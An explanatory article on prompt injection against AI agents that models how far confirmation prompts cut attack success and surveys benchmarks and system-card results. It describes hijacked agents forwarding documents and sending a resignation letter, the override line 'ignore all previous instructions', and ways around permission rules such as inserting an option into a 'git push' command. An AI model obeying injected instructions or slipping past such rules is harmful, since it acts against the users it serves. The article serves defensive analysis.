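# Prompt injection attacks on AI agents and whether confirmation prompts reduce their success

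## How injected instructions take control of an agent, and what a confirmation prompt does

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model acts on them as if they came from the person or company it works for. With a simple chatbot, the usual damage is a bad answer. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read a mailbox, send messages, run commands on a computer or buy things. An attacker who takes control of an agent can do some of these things through the victim's accounts.

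No developer has found a way to make models immune to prompt injection. A common safeguard is a confirmation prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse a specific risky action, such as sending an email or running a command, before the agent takes it. In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's AI Red Team (security staff who play the attacker) calls manual approval the most common way to manage the risk in coding agents. The team also warns that users may fall into the habit of approving risky actions without reviewing them.

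### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The software around the model adds the user's request to a longer text, the prompt, which already contains the developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The software converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and the model produces new tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the software to do something, such as list the files in a folder.

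The model only outputs text. The software runs each tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Everything the agent has come across sits in one growing text. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so whatever a tool returned stays in the model's input for the rest of the conversation, unless the text grows so long that the software replaces it with a condensed version. The items in this text are labeled. OpenAI's system ranks messages by role, from "system" at the top through "developer" and "user" down to "assistant", and records tool results as a separate type of item. But the labels are also part of the input, and the model has to learn from training how much weight to give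 them.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

The weakness is older than agents. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted some experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. One prompt told the model to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence itself was an order to ignore those directions and output a silly phrase, and GPT-3 output the silly phrase. Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks, and the model still fell for it. The next day the software developer Simon Willison proposed a name for the problem: Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, called it prompt injection, after SQL injection. (A Twitter user had used the phrase that May, but Willison's post made it stick.)

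Programs use SQL to query databases. A careless website builds its query by inserting whatever a visitor types into the middle of a command. A visitor can then type a quotation mark followed by their own command, which the database runs, and can delete a whole table of users this way. Parameterized queries prevent this. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text and sends the text separately. The database fixes the command's structure before inserting the text, so it can treat whatever the visitor typed only as a value.

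Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted to having "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". In April 2023, Willison added a note to the original post, calling the two-slot solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of models.

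The fix for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection because SQL has a grammar that a parser can use to tell code from data, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. English has no equivalent rules for separating instructions from data. "Please send this to Anna" could be an instruction to the agent or a line from somebody else's letter, and only the context shows which. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C says that there is no data or instruction inside a language model, only a next token to predict. Marking off untrusted text with tags and warnings is useful practice, but these measures "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*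 (2026).

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models separate instructions from the data they are given to process. Each of its 9,160 test items had a stray question that could go into either the instructions or the data. In one item, the model had to judge the mood of a passage about a failed product launch, and the passage ended with a request for the name for a group of crows. If the output contained the word "murder", the model had answered the question instead of treating it as part of the passage. None of the models tested separated instructions from data well, and careful prompting and extra training either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models are now old, and the test involved no attacker and no tools, so the results show that the models confused instructions with data, but not how often attacks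 on agents succeed.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages under different role labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. When they then gave the model text that sounded like a user but carried a tool label, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, with no person there to refuse, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. Crude attacks now mostly fail. A plain fake command hidden in a web page worked in 2% of runs or fewer on all but one of the models they tested. They suspect that models have memorised what familiar attacks look like, which would give little protection against unfamiliar ones.

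There is also a mathematical argument that the problem will not go away entirely. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, imagine an observer who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate anyone can achieve is

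½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text have identical distributions of representations to 1 when they never overlap. Perfect guessing needs a TV of exactly 1. At the level of single tokens this is out of reach, because the model converts a word like "send" into the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, where context has changed those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove one.

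The result rules out a guarantee but leaves room for improvement. A TV of 0.98 would mean an error of 1%, which might be good enough for ordinary mail but poor against someone who can write a thousand versions of a message. The result also applies only to decisions made inside the model. Pant and colleagues exempt designs in which a separate mechanism decides whether a tool call goes ahead, and some confirmation prompts are part of such a mechanism.

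### Direct and indirect injection

Goodside's experiments used direct injection, in which a user attacks the application they are using, perhaps to get around its rules or extract its hidden instructions. In indirect injection, an attacker who never uses the application puts instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and an agent later reads them while working for someone else.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and gave the first systematic account of it. Companies had begun to connect models to search engines and documents, and the researchers saw that anyone who could write a page the model would retrieve could also write into its prompt. An attacker could publish the page and wait, or email the text to the victim, and the text could be invisible to a human reader. They demonstrated attacks on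 Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on code-completion tools, and described possible consequences, including data theft, fraud and messages that make an email assistant forward them to other people. One of their scenarios was a personal assistant that can read and send email and access private data, which is now an ordinary product.

A confirmation prompt can help against an indirect attack, because the user is the victim and has good reason to refuse if they notice the attack. In a direct attack, the user is the attacker and would simply approve the action. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) defines prompt injection as a third party misleading the model, and compares it to phishing. The evidence on confirmation prompts is therefore almost entirely about indirect injection.

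### An inbox example

Take an invented case. Ruth has an agent with access to her email, and one morning she asks it to summarise her unread messages.

1. The software adds Ruth's request to the prompt, and the model replies with a tool call for the unread mail.
2. The software fetches five messages and appends them to the prompt. Four are ordinary. The fifth, from a stranger, includes a line addressed to any assistant that may be processing the mailbox, with a request to forward the document "Allotment plan" to the stranger's address.
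3. The software queries the model again. Ruth's request and the stranger's line now sit in the same stream of text. A model that kept the two apart would mention the odd request in its summary and do nothing else about it.
4. This model emits a tool call to find the allotment plan, then another to send it to the stranger. Both have exactly the format they would have if Ruth had wanted them.
5. With no safeguard in place, the software sends the document. The model goes on to write the summary, and Ruth may never find out.

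Similar things have happened in tests. Zverev and colleagues set up a small model, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, as an email client that was never to act on requests found in emails. They told it to summarise a message about a team event from "Daniel", who was not an attacker. The message asked for a reply with the subject "Confirm", and the model called the function that sends email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described a more harmful case, which the company's own automated attacker had found in testing. A planted email directed the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to write to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks of this sort.

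A confirmation prompt comes between steps 4 and 5. The software holds back the tool call and shows Ruth that the agent is trying to send "Allotment plan" to an address she does not know. She asked for a summary, so an attempt to send anything is a clue that something is wrong. If she refuses, the document is not sent.

By that point the agent is already following the stranger's instructions, and her refusal does not change that. The email is still in the prompt at every later step, so the agent may try again, perhaps in a different way. Whether the agent continues after a refusal depends on the product. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plain "No" in the main conversation stops the work. If the user adds a comment to the "No", the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working.

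Some injected instructions cause harm without triggering a confirmation prompt. If the stranger had told the model to leave a message out of the summary, or to describe a fake invoice as genuine, Ruth would have had no action to approve. Greshake and colleagues already counted doctored summaries among the dangers.

A subtler version of the attack needs no injected instruction. Suppose Ruth had asked the agent to send the plan to her neighbour, and the stranger's email falsely stated that the neighbour had a new address. Ruth would then see a confirmation prompt she was expecting, for an action she had asked for, but with the wrong address. In its analysis of tool arguments, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that hostile data can distort what an agent does even if the agent never obeys an outside instruction.

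### Who decides to ask

In some products, the model determines when to show a confirmation prompt. In others, ordinary software shows one whenever the agent attempts a listed action. Many products use both methods, and the prompts can look the same to the user.

Google's Chrome browser has both. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) writes that the browser checks each destination against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and requires confirmation before the agent goes to one. It also asks before the agent signs in to a site with a saved password. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause" and get permission, which depends on a model recognising when to do so. Ruth's forwarded document would fall under this weaker promise because it is a message.

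If the model that decides whether to ask the user for confirmation has also read the attacker's text, the attacker can try to make it send a document and also treat the sending as too routine to mention. Pant and colleagues include decisions to authorise a tool call among the outputs that untrusted text can influence. A confirmation prompt that the model itself chooses whether to show may work well when the agent is merely unsure and fail when an attacker has taken it over.

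Software-enforced prompts avoid that weakness. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a user or an organisation can write rules that allow an action without a prompt, deny it, or require a prompt every time. The software checks for a matching "deny" rule first, then an "ask" rule, then an "allow" rule. Because the rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", no wording in an email or a web page can override them.

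A rule also misses whatever its author did not think to write down. Claude Code matches rules for shell commands against the command's text, so a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which upload code to a shared server, misses the same upload when an option comes between "git" and "push". More generally, NVIDIA's red team warns that once an approved command starts another program, the agent's software can no longer monitor what that program does, and that attackers often reach a restricted tool through a permitted one. Designers also don't want a prompt for everything. Claude Code normally runs commands that only read files without asking, since prompting for each one would make it tiresome to use.

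### What one approval covers

The narrowest approval covers a single action, such as sending a particular document to a particular address once. Most products also offer broader approvals. When Claude Code needs approval to run a project's test suite, its prompt offers a plain "Yes", a "Yes" that also turns off prompts for commands of that form, sometimes a "Yes" that hands later decisions to an automatic reviewer, and "No". For a shell command, the second option saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project, whereas permission to edit files lapses when the session ends.

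With a standing rule, the user decides earlier, when they know less. If Ruth had chosen "always allow" on Monday, when the agent wanted to send a harmless reply, the stranger's request would go through on Tuesday without a prompt. A rule limited to mail to her sister would not cover the stranger. NVIDIA's red team recommends requiring approval every time an agent tries to take an action that would breach its isolation, such as opening a new network connection, and calls the allow-once, run-many approach inadequate for these actions.

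A user can also accept or reject an agent's plan as a whole. An injected instruction is easier to notice if the agent writes the plan before it reads any outside text. If Ruth's agent wrote its plan before opening the mailbox, the plan would list only fetching and summarising the messages, so the forwarding would stand out. A plan written after the agent had read the stranger's email could include the forwarding as one item among ten. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and explores before it proposes a plan, so outside text can already have shaped what the user sees.

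After approving the plan, the user may still see more prompts. Anthropic's documentation says that the user chooses at that point between reviewing each edit by hand and switching to "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions instead. Interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default, although explicit "ask" rules still produce a prompt. Many users will therefore see far fewer prompts than the permission system could generate.

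### Hijack rate, coverage and refusal rate

A confirmation prompt protects Ruth's document only if the software shows her the prompt and she refuses the action. Three quantities describe how often attacks get past these steps, and studies usually measure only one of them.

The hijack rate is the share of attacks in which the agent attempts the attacker's action, before any person can intervene. Ruth's agent made that attempt at step 4. Coverage is the share of those harmful attempts that trigger a confirmation prompt. It falls when the model doesn't trigger one, when no rule matches the action, or when an old "always allow" still applies. The refusal rate is the share of confirmation prompts for harmful actions that the user refuses. It depends on what the prompt shows and how closely the user reads it, which may depend on how many harmless prompts they have approved that day.

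Published tests often report an "attack success rate" instead, meaning the share of test attacks that reach the attacker's goal as that test defines it. If no person takes part in the test, this is usually the same as a hijack rate. An experiment that shows people a dangerous command and records their answers measures how often people refuse, but a real agent might never have shown them that confirmation prompt.

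## Theory: how much a confirmation prompt could reduce successful attacks

Call the hijack rate *a*, the coverage *g* and the refusal rate *d*. A hijacked agent can get its action through in two ways. Either no prompt appears, with probability 1 − *g*, or a prompt appears and the user approves it, with probability *g*(1 − *d*). Attacks therefore succeed at the rate

*a*[(1 − *g*) + *g*(1 − *d*)] = *a*(1 − *gd*).

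Without prompts the rate would be *a*, so prompts remove a fraction *gd* of the successes, whatever *a* happens to be.

Suppose *a* is 0.10, *g* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.5. These values are made up; refusal rates measured in experiments with people appear later. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 hijack the agent. Ten of the resulting actions run without a prompt. The other 90 trigger one, and users refuse 45 and approve 45. So 55 attacks succeed instead of 100, and the success rate falls from 10% to 5.5%.

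The cut can never be larger than the smaller of *g* and *d*. With a refusal rate of 0.5, prompting for every harmful action would stop only half of them. If the two numbers are equal, a 90% cut needs each to be about 0.95. Raising the lower number also increases the cut more than raising the higher one by the same amount. In the invented case, raising coverage from 0.9 to 1 takes the cut from 45% to 50%, while raising the refusal rate from 0.5 to 0.6 takes it to 54%.

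When the formula's values come from separate studies, the refusal rate has to describe the same harmful actions that trigger prompts in the product. If an experiment shows people a blatantly destructive command, their answers may not predict well how users would respond in a product whose prompts mostly concern plausible emails. The formula also assumes that *a* is the same with and without prompts, which would be false if a developer relied on the prompt and put less work into making the model resist attacks.

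### Repeated attempts

The stranger who wrote to Ruth can try again. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ without prompts and 1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *gd*))ⁿ with them. The figures below are for the invented case. The last column assumes instead that the user's first refusal ends the campaign, perhaps because she finds the email and deletes it.

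| Attempts | No prompts | Prompts, attacker keeps trying | Prompts, first refusal ends the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 24.6% | 22.5% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 67.7% | 48.3% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 94.1% | 54.7% |

Over 20 attempts, confirmation prompts reduce the chance of at least one successful attack from 87.8% to 67.7%. This is a relative reduction of about 23%, compared with 45% for a single attempt, and by 50 attempts it falls to about 5%. Prompts therefore mostly delay an attacker who can keep trying. The chance of at least one success passes 50% after seven attempts without prompts and after 13 with them.

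The average number of successes still falls by 45%, from 2 to 1.1 in 20 attempts. Which figure matters depends on the attacker's goal. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. In the invented case, prompts would spare 45 of the 100 people that email would otherwise harm. Prompts would give much less protection to a company director who receives 20 different emails from one determined attacker.

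Independence is a poor assumption, though. Anthropic's card reports a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It hijacked the agent in 9.26% of attempts, with no person there to confirm the agent's actions. (A safety filter passed most of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.) If every attempt had had the same independent 9.26% chance of success, the agent would have resisted all 200 attempts in a given scenario about four times in a billion. It did so in nine of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 shows a smaller gap over fewer attempts. Attacks hijacked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 3.1% of single attempts and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with the 37.6% expected if attempts were independent.

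Some targets are harder to attack than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) includes this variation in a model of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer a harmful request. Each request has its own fixed chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1), and attempts are independent only for a given request. If the hijack rate in the invented case also varies between targets, following a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9 (average 10%), the share of targets not yet hijacked after *n* attempts without prompts is 9/(9 + *n*), which falls much more slowly than 0.9ⁿ. After 20 attempts the attacker has succeeded against 69% of targets, compared with 87.8% under independence. Prompts with the same coverage and refusal rate as before lower this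 to 54%, a relative reduction of 21%. The attacker succeeds less often overall, but repeated attempts reduce the benefit of the prompts about as much as before.

The prompt keeps its full benefit if the user learns from a refusal. In the table's last column, each attempt has a 5.5% chance of succeeding and a 4.5% chance of ending the campaign, so success comes before detection 55 times in 100 however long the campaign lasts, and the full 45% reduction remains. Anthropic similarly notes that real attackers' repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. But the benefit depends on Ruth understanding what she has refused. If she thinks the agent has just made a mistake, she may click "No" and carry on, leaving the email in her inbox.

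In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) simulated human approval with no fixed rules behind it and found that it failed against persistent attempts. They assumed the reviewers' error rates rather than measuring them.

### Weighting attacks by severity

A success rate counts every successful attack equally, whether it leaks a shopping list or empties a bank account. The benchmark behind the GPT-5.6 Sol figures reports stolen data, destroyed data, compromised systems and unwanted payments together. This matters more because confirmation prompts probably don't catch all of these equally well. A rule can easily specify payments, but a leak can take the form of almost any outgoing message.

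To allow for this, give each kind of attack *i* its own hijack rate, coverage and refusal rate, calculate each hijack rate as a share of all attacks, and multiply by a severity *s*. The expected harm per attack is then

Σ *aᵢ sᵢ* (1 − *gᵢ dᵢ*).

In a version of the invented case, 80 of the 100 hijacks attempt payments and 20 attempt to leak documents. Prompts appear for every payment but only half the leaks, so overall coverage is still 0.9, and users refuse half of the prompts they see. The prompts stop 40 payments and 5 leaks, the same 45% cut as before. If a leak does 10 units of harm and a payment does 1, total harm falls from 280 units to 190, or by 32%. If a payment does 10 units and a leak does 1, total harm falls from 820 units to 415, or by 49%.

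Severity also matters for attacks that leave the user nothing to approve, such as the fake invoice in the inbox example. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on browsing agents, separates attacks that change only the agent's answer from attacks that change something in the application. With up to 64 attempts per task, attacks on the answer succeeded on 40.57% of tasks against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, and attacks on the application succeeded on 7.90%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. An automated check judged success, so these figures measure the model's behavior and not a user's decisions. Coverage is zero for an altered answer unless the agent then acts on it. Many altered answers will be trivial, but the fake invoice could cost as much as a fraudulent payment, because Ruth may pay it herself.

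*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) scored an automatic filter that decides which of a coding agent's actions to send to a person. The penalty was 1 for a needless question, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should never run. On a set of 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, asking about almost everything gave the lowest penalty. Turan set these weights by judgement and acknowledges that a ratio milder than 50 to 1 would favour asking less. The calculation also treated the reviewer as always right, but real reviewers make mistakes.

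### Why people approve rare harmful actions

Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence. *Beyond detection rate* describes the basic version. Each case has some amount of evidence on a single scale, the amounts for harmful and harmless cases overlap, and the person responds when the evidence passes a threshold called the criterion. For Ruth, the evidence might be an unfamiliar address or an action she didn't ask for. Refusing a harmful action is a hit, approving one is a miss, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. The refusal rate *d* is therefore her hit rate.

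Sensitivity is the distance between the harmful and harmless cases on that scale, in standard deviations. It depends on both the person and what the prompt shows. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems, and lists poor interfaces and too little time among the reasons they miss warning signs.

Sensitivity alone does not fix the refusal rate, because Ruth also has to decide how suspicious to be. If the two kinds of case follow bell curves of equal width, the threshold with the lowest expected cost lies at

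*D*/2 + (1/*D*) × ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*M*)]

standard deviations above the average harmless case. Here *D* is sensitivity, *p* is the share of prompts that are harmful, and *F* and *M* are the costs of a false alarm and a miss.

Suppose *D* is 2 and the two errors are equally bad, so the best threshold is the one that gives Ruth the fewest mistakes. If half of all prompts are for harmful actions, that threshold is 1, and she refuses 84% of the harmful actions and 16% of the harmless ones. If one prompt in 100 is for a harmful action, the best threshold rises to 3.3. She then refuses about 10% of the harmful actions and almost none of the harmless ones, even though she can tell them apart as well as before.

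A miss may do far more harm than a false alarm. If it does 99 times as much, the best threshold goes back to 1. But out of 1,000 prompts she would then refuse about 8 of the 10 harmful actions and about 157 of the 990 harmless ones, and I doubt many people would keep using an agent if they had to refuse that many harmless actions.

People in experiments do shift their thresholds this way. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their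 sensitivity showed no reliable change. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect despite their training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

In these experiments, people looked for objects in pictures, and the shift may be smaller for someone approving an agent's actions. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, but Ruth usually won't get that feedback. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people even shifted the other way and counted more borderline cases as members of the rare category. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. On the other hand, targets appeared in 2–5% of trials in most of the experiments, and harmful prompts may be much rarer than that in ordinary use, which could make the shift larger.

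Attackers can also lower sensitivity by choosing actions that look normal. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* treats the similarity between targets and harmless cases as a basic part of the decision, alongside the consequences of each error. If a well-chosen action reduces *D* from 2 to 0.5 and Ruth keeps her threshold at 1, her refusal rate drops from 84% to 31%. Dziemian (2026) describes a competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and every model proved vulnerable. However, the competition did not measure how often real users would refuse.

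The refusal rate can also fall as prompts multiply. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that a trained, motivated analyst's ability to identify threats can begin to decline in under 20 minutes. Extra prompts for harmless actions add to the reviewer's workload and make harmful actions a smaller share of the prompts. In Turan's model of a reviewer who tires, more dangerous actions get through when every action requires confirmation than when somewhat fewer do, though Turan assumed the rate of tiring. In the invented case, extending prompts to every action would raise coverage from 0.9 to 1, but by the formula, more attacks would succeed than before if the extra prompts lowered the refusal rate from 0.5 to below 0.45.

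## Tests of models alone: how often injected instructions succeed

Most published tests of prompt injection measure something close to *a*, the hijack rate in the previous section's formula. Testers run an agent on tasks that contain planted attacks and count how often the attacks work. Some of the tests described here use human attackers, but none has a person in the user's role to approve or refuse actions, so the results can't show whether a confirmation prompt would have appeared or how a user would have answered it.

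For models released in 2026, published success rates for injected instructions range from 0% to more than 90%. Both figures come from tests of Claude Opus 5. Much of this variation comes from the testers' choices.

### How a test produces a percentage

To test Ruth's agent, a researcher would build a fake mailbox and give the agent a task, such as summarising the unread messages. The researcher would then plant an email telling the agent to carry out an attacker's goal, such as forwarding the allotment plan, and write a rule for judging whether the attack succeeded. Pairing many tasks with many goals produces a benchmark, a set of tests that other people can run on new models. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the attack succeeds.

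*InjecAgent* (Zhan and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first benchmarks of this kind, with 1,054 cases. The researchers gave the model a user's request and a ready-made tool result containing the attacker's instruction, then checked which tool the model called next. An agent built on GPT-4 followed the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases. Adding a line that told the model to ignore all previous instructions raised the figure to 47%. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and Ye and colleagues found that attacks this crude now mostly fail.

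*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) replaced the ready-made tool results with simulated applications that the agent could operate: an office suite with email and a calendar, a chat workspace, a travel site and a bank. It combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. When the agent finishes, ordinary code inspects the state of the application to check, for example, whether the agent made the payment the attacker wanted.

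AgentDojo also measures useful work by the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack and the share it completes under attack without doing what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is hard to interpret without these scores. Suppose a filter protects Ruth by deleting every email that contains a request. Her agent will almost never follow an injected instruction, but it will also never tell her that her sister wants her to ring back. Anthropic's tables of injection results give attack success rates with no matching score for useful work, although its system cards report the models' general abilities elsewhere.

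InjecAgent and AgentDojo also define success differently. Tool calls in InjecAgent have no real effect, so an attack succeeds if the model makes the call. In AgentDojo, the attacker's goal must actually be achieved. If Ruth's agent tries to forward the plan but gets the address wrong, the attack would count as a success under InjecAgent's rule and a failure under AgentDojo's.

The hijack rate in the formula, *a*, counts attempts. If only a share *q* of attempted actions would work, a check of the end state measures *aq* instead, and confirmation prompts reduce that to *aq*(1 − *gd*). The relative cut is still *gd*, provided that users see and refuse prompts equally often for attempts that would fail and attempts that would work. But a rate based on the end state understates how many confirmation prompts for harmful actions users would see, because attempts that would fail can trigger prompts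 too.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The researchers behind a benchmark usually write its attacks once, and everyone then reuses them. Developers train their models against similar text, and after a while the benchmark stops telling models apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for models the company updated in August, includes a test of known attacks delivered through connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score of 1.000. A month later, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company dropped that test and a similar one for search and function calls because recent models had saturated them. The same card gives GPT-5.6 Sol an attack success rate of 27.0% within 15 attempts on a set of newer attacks. (OpenAI had released two versions of Sol, and the two results may not come from the same one.)

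In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published test results for an AgentDojo agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Red-teamers from the US institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for the same agent, and the best of them succeeded in 81%. Testing only existing attacks would therefore have underestimated the risk about sevenfold.

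*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human red-teamers, and got success rates above 90% against most of the 12. Anthropic cites the study in its July and September 2026 cards, where it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

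The measured success rate also depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red and compared it with human red-teamers on scenarios it had not trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while the human red-teamers did so in 13%.

The clearest recent case is Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the hijacking competition, has an automated attacker called Shade. For Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 scenarios, then runs it unchanged against the newer model in the same scenarios. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of Shade's attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. In September, Anthropic put the figure at 2.68%. It also reported that a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts.

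The rise from 0.56% to 2.68% came from the fallback mentioned earlier, in which a safety filter passes requests that look like hacking to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The September tests were the first to include it. Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack, served 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no fallback, scored about 0.3% in both cards. The rise to 90.93% came from the stronger attacker, which hijacked Opus 5 itself as well as Opus 4.8.

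The 90.93% comes from a stress test and is probably far above what a typical phishing email would achieve, but it shows that the earlier 0.56% was a poor guide to what a better attacker could do. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because Shade practises on the same scenarios it is tested on, with 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker usually does not know how the victim has set up the agent. However, Shade learned its methods on older models. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 would have an advantage that Shade lacked, and anyone with an account can practise on a released model.

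### How many attempts, and how to count them

The same test can give both an attempt-level rate, the share of all attempts that succeed, and a scenario-level rate, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The scenario-level rate rises with the number of attempts allowed. In Anthropic's July test of browsing agents, professional red-teamers' attacks hijacked Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts. With ten attempts per scenario, they succeeded at least once in 81 of 129 scenarios, or 63%.

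News reports often quote the success rate for a single attempt or for repeated attempts, but not both. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives both for an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The same attacks got through Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

A defence can also greatly reduce the share of attempts that succeed without reducing the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic's products include "probes", which inspect tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Against the stronger Shade, probes cut the success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%, a reduction of 80%, but at least one of the 200 attempts still worked in all 40 scenarios. As in the earlier calculation for confirmation prompts, a safeguard that stops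 a fixed share of attempts does little more than delay an attacker who keeps trying.

### Coding, browsing and controlling a screen

The same model can resist injected instructions well in one kind of work and badly in another. VentureBeat, a technology news site, pointed out an example in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. If the test used the same 14 scenarios as Anthropic's later ones, those last two percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios.

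VentureBeat reported that attempts on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards, and far more often in the browser. In the July card, the gap between coding and the browser was even wider for Mythos 5. Without safeguards, attempts succeeded 0.45% of the time in coding, 0.82% in screen control and 29.7% in the browser.

The attacker changed along with the setting, so the figures do not quite show that browsers are dangerous and code editors fairly safe. Shade produced the attacks for coding and screen control, and human professionals produced those for the browser. According to the September card, the red-teamers developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on later models. If the July test worked the same way, Opus 4.8's 31.5% may partly reflect how closely it resembles Opus 4.7.

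Claude Fable 5.1's results show that the ranking of settings can change with the attacks used. On Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks from its competitions, screen control was the model's weakest setting, with a 4.1% success rate within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding. Against the original Shade, the order reversed, with 9.26% of attempts succeeding in coding and 0.07% in screen control. Most of the coding failures came from the fallback to Opus 4.8, which served 95% of the coding requests that received a valid response. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack.

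The result was the same with the stronger Shade, where none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a hijack. But the filter handed over the requests that looked most like hacking, and these may have included the most effective attacks. We therefore can't tell from these results how Fable 5.1 would have handled those requests.

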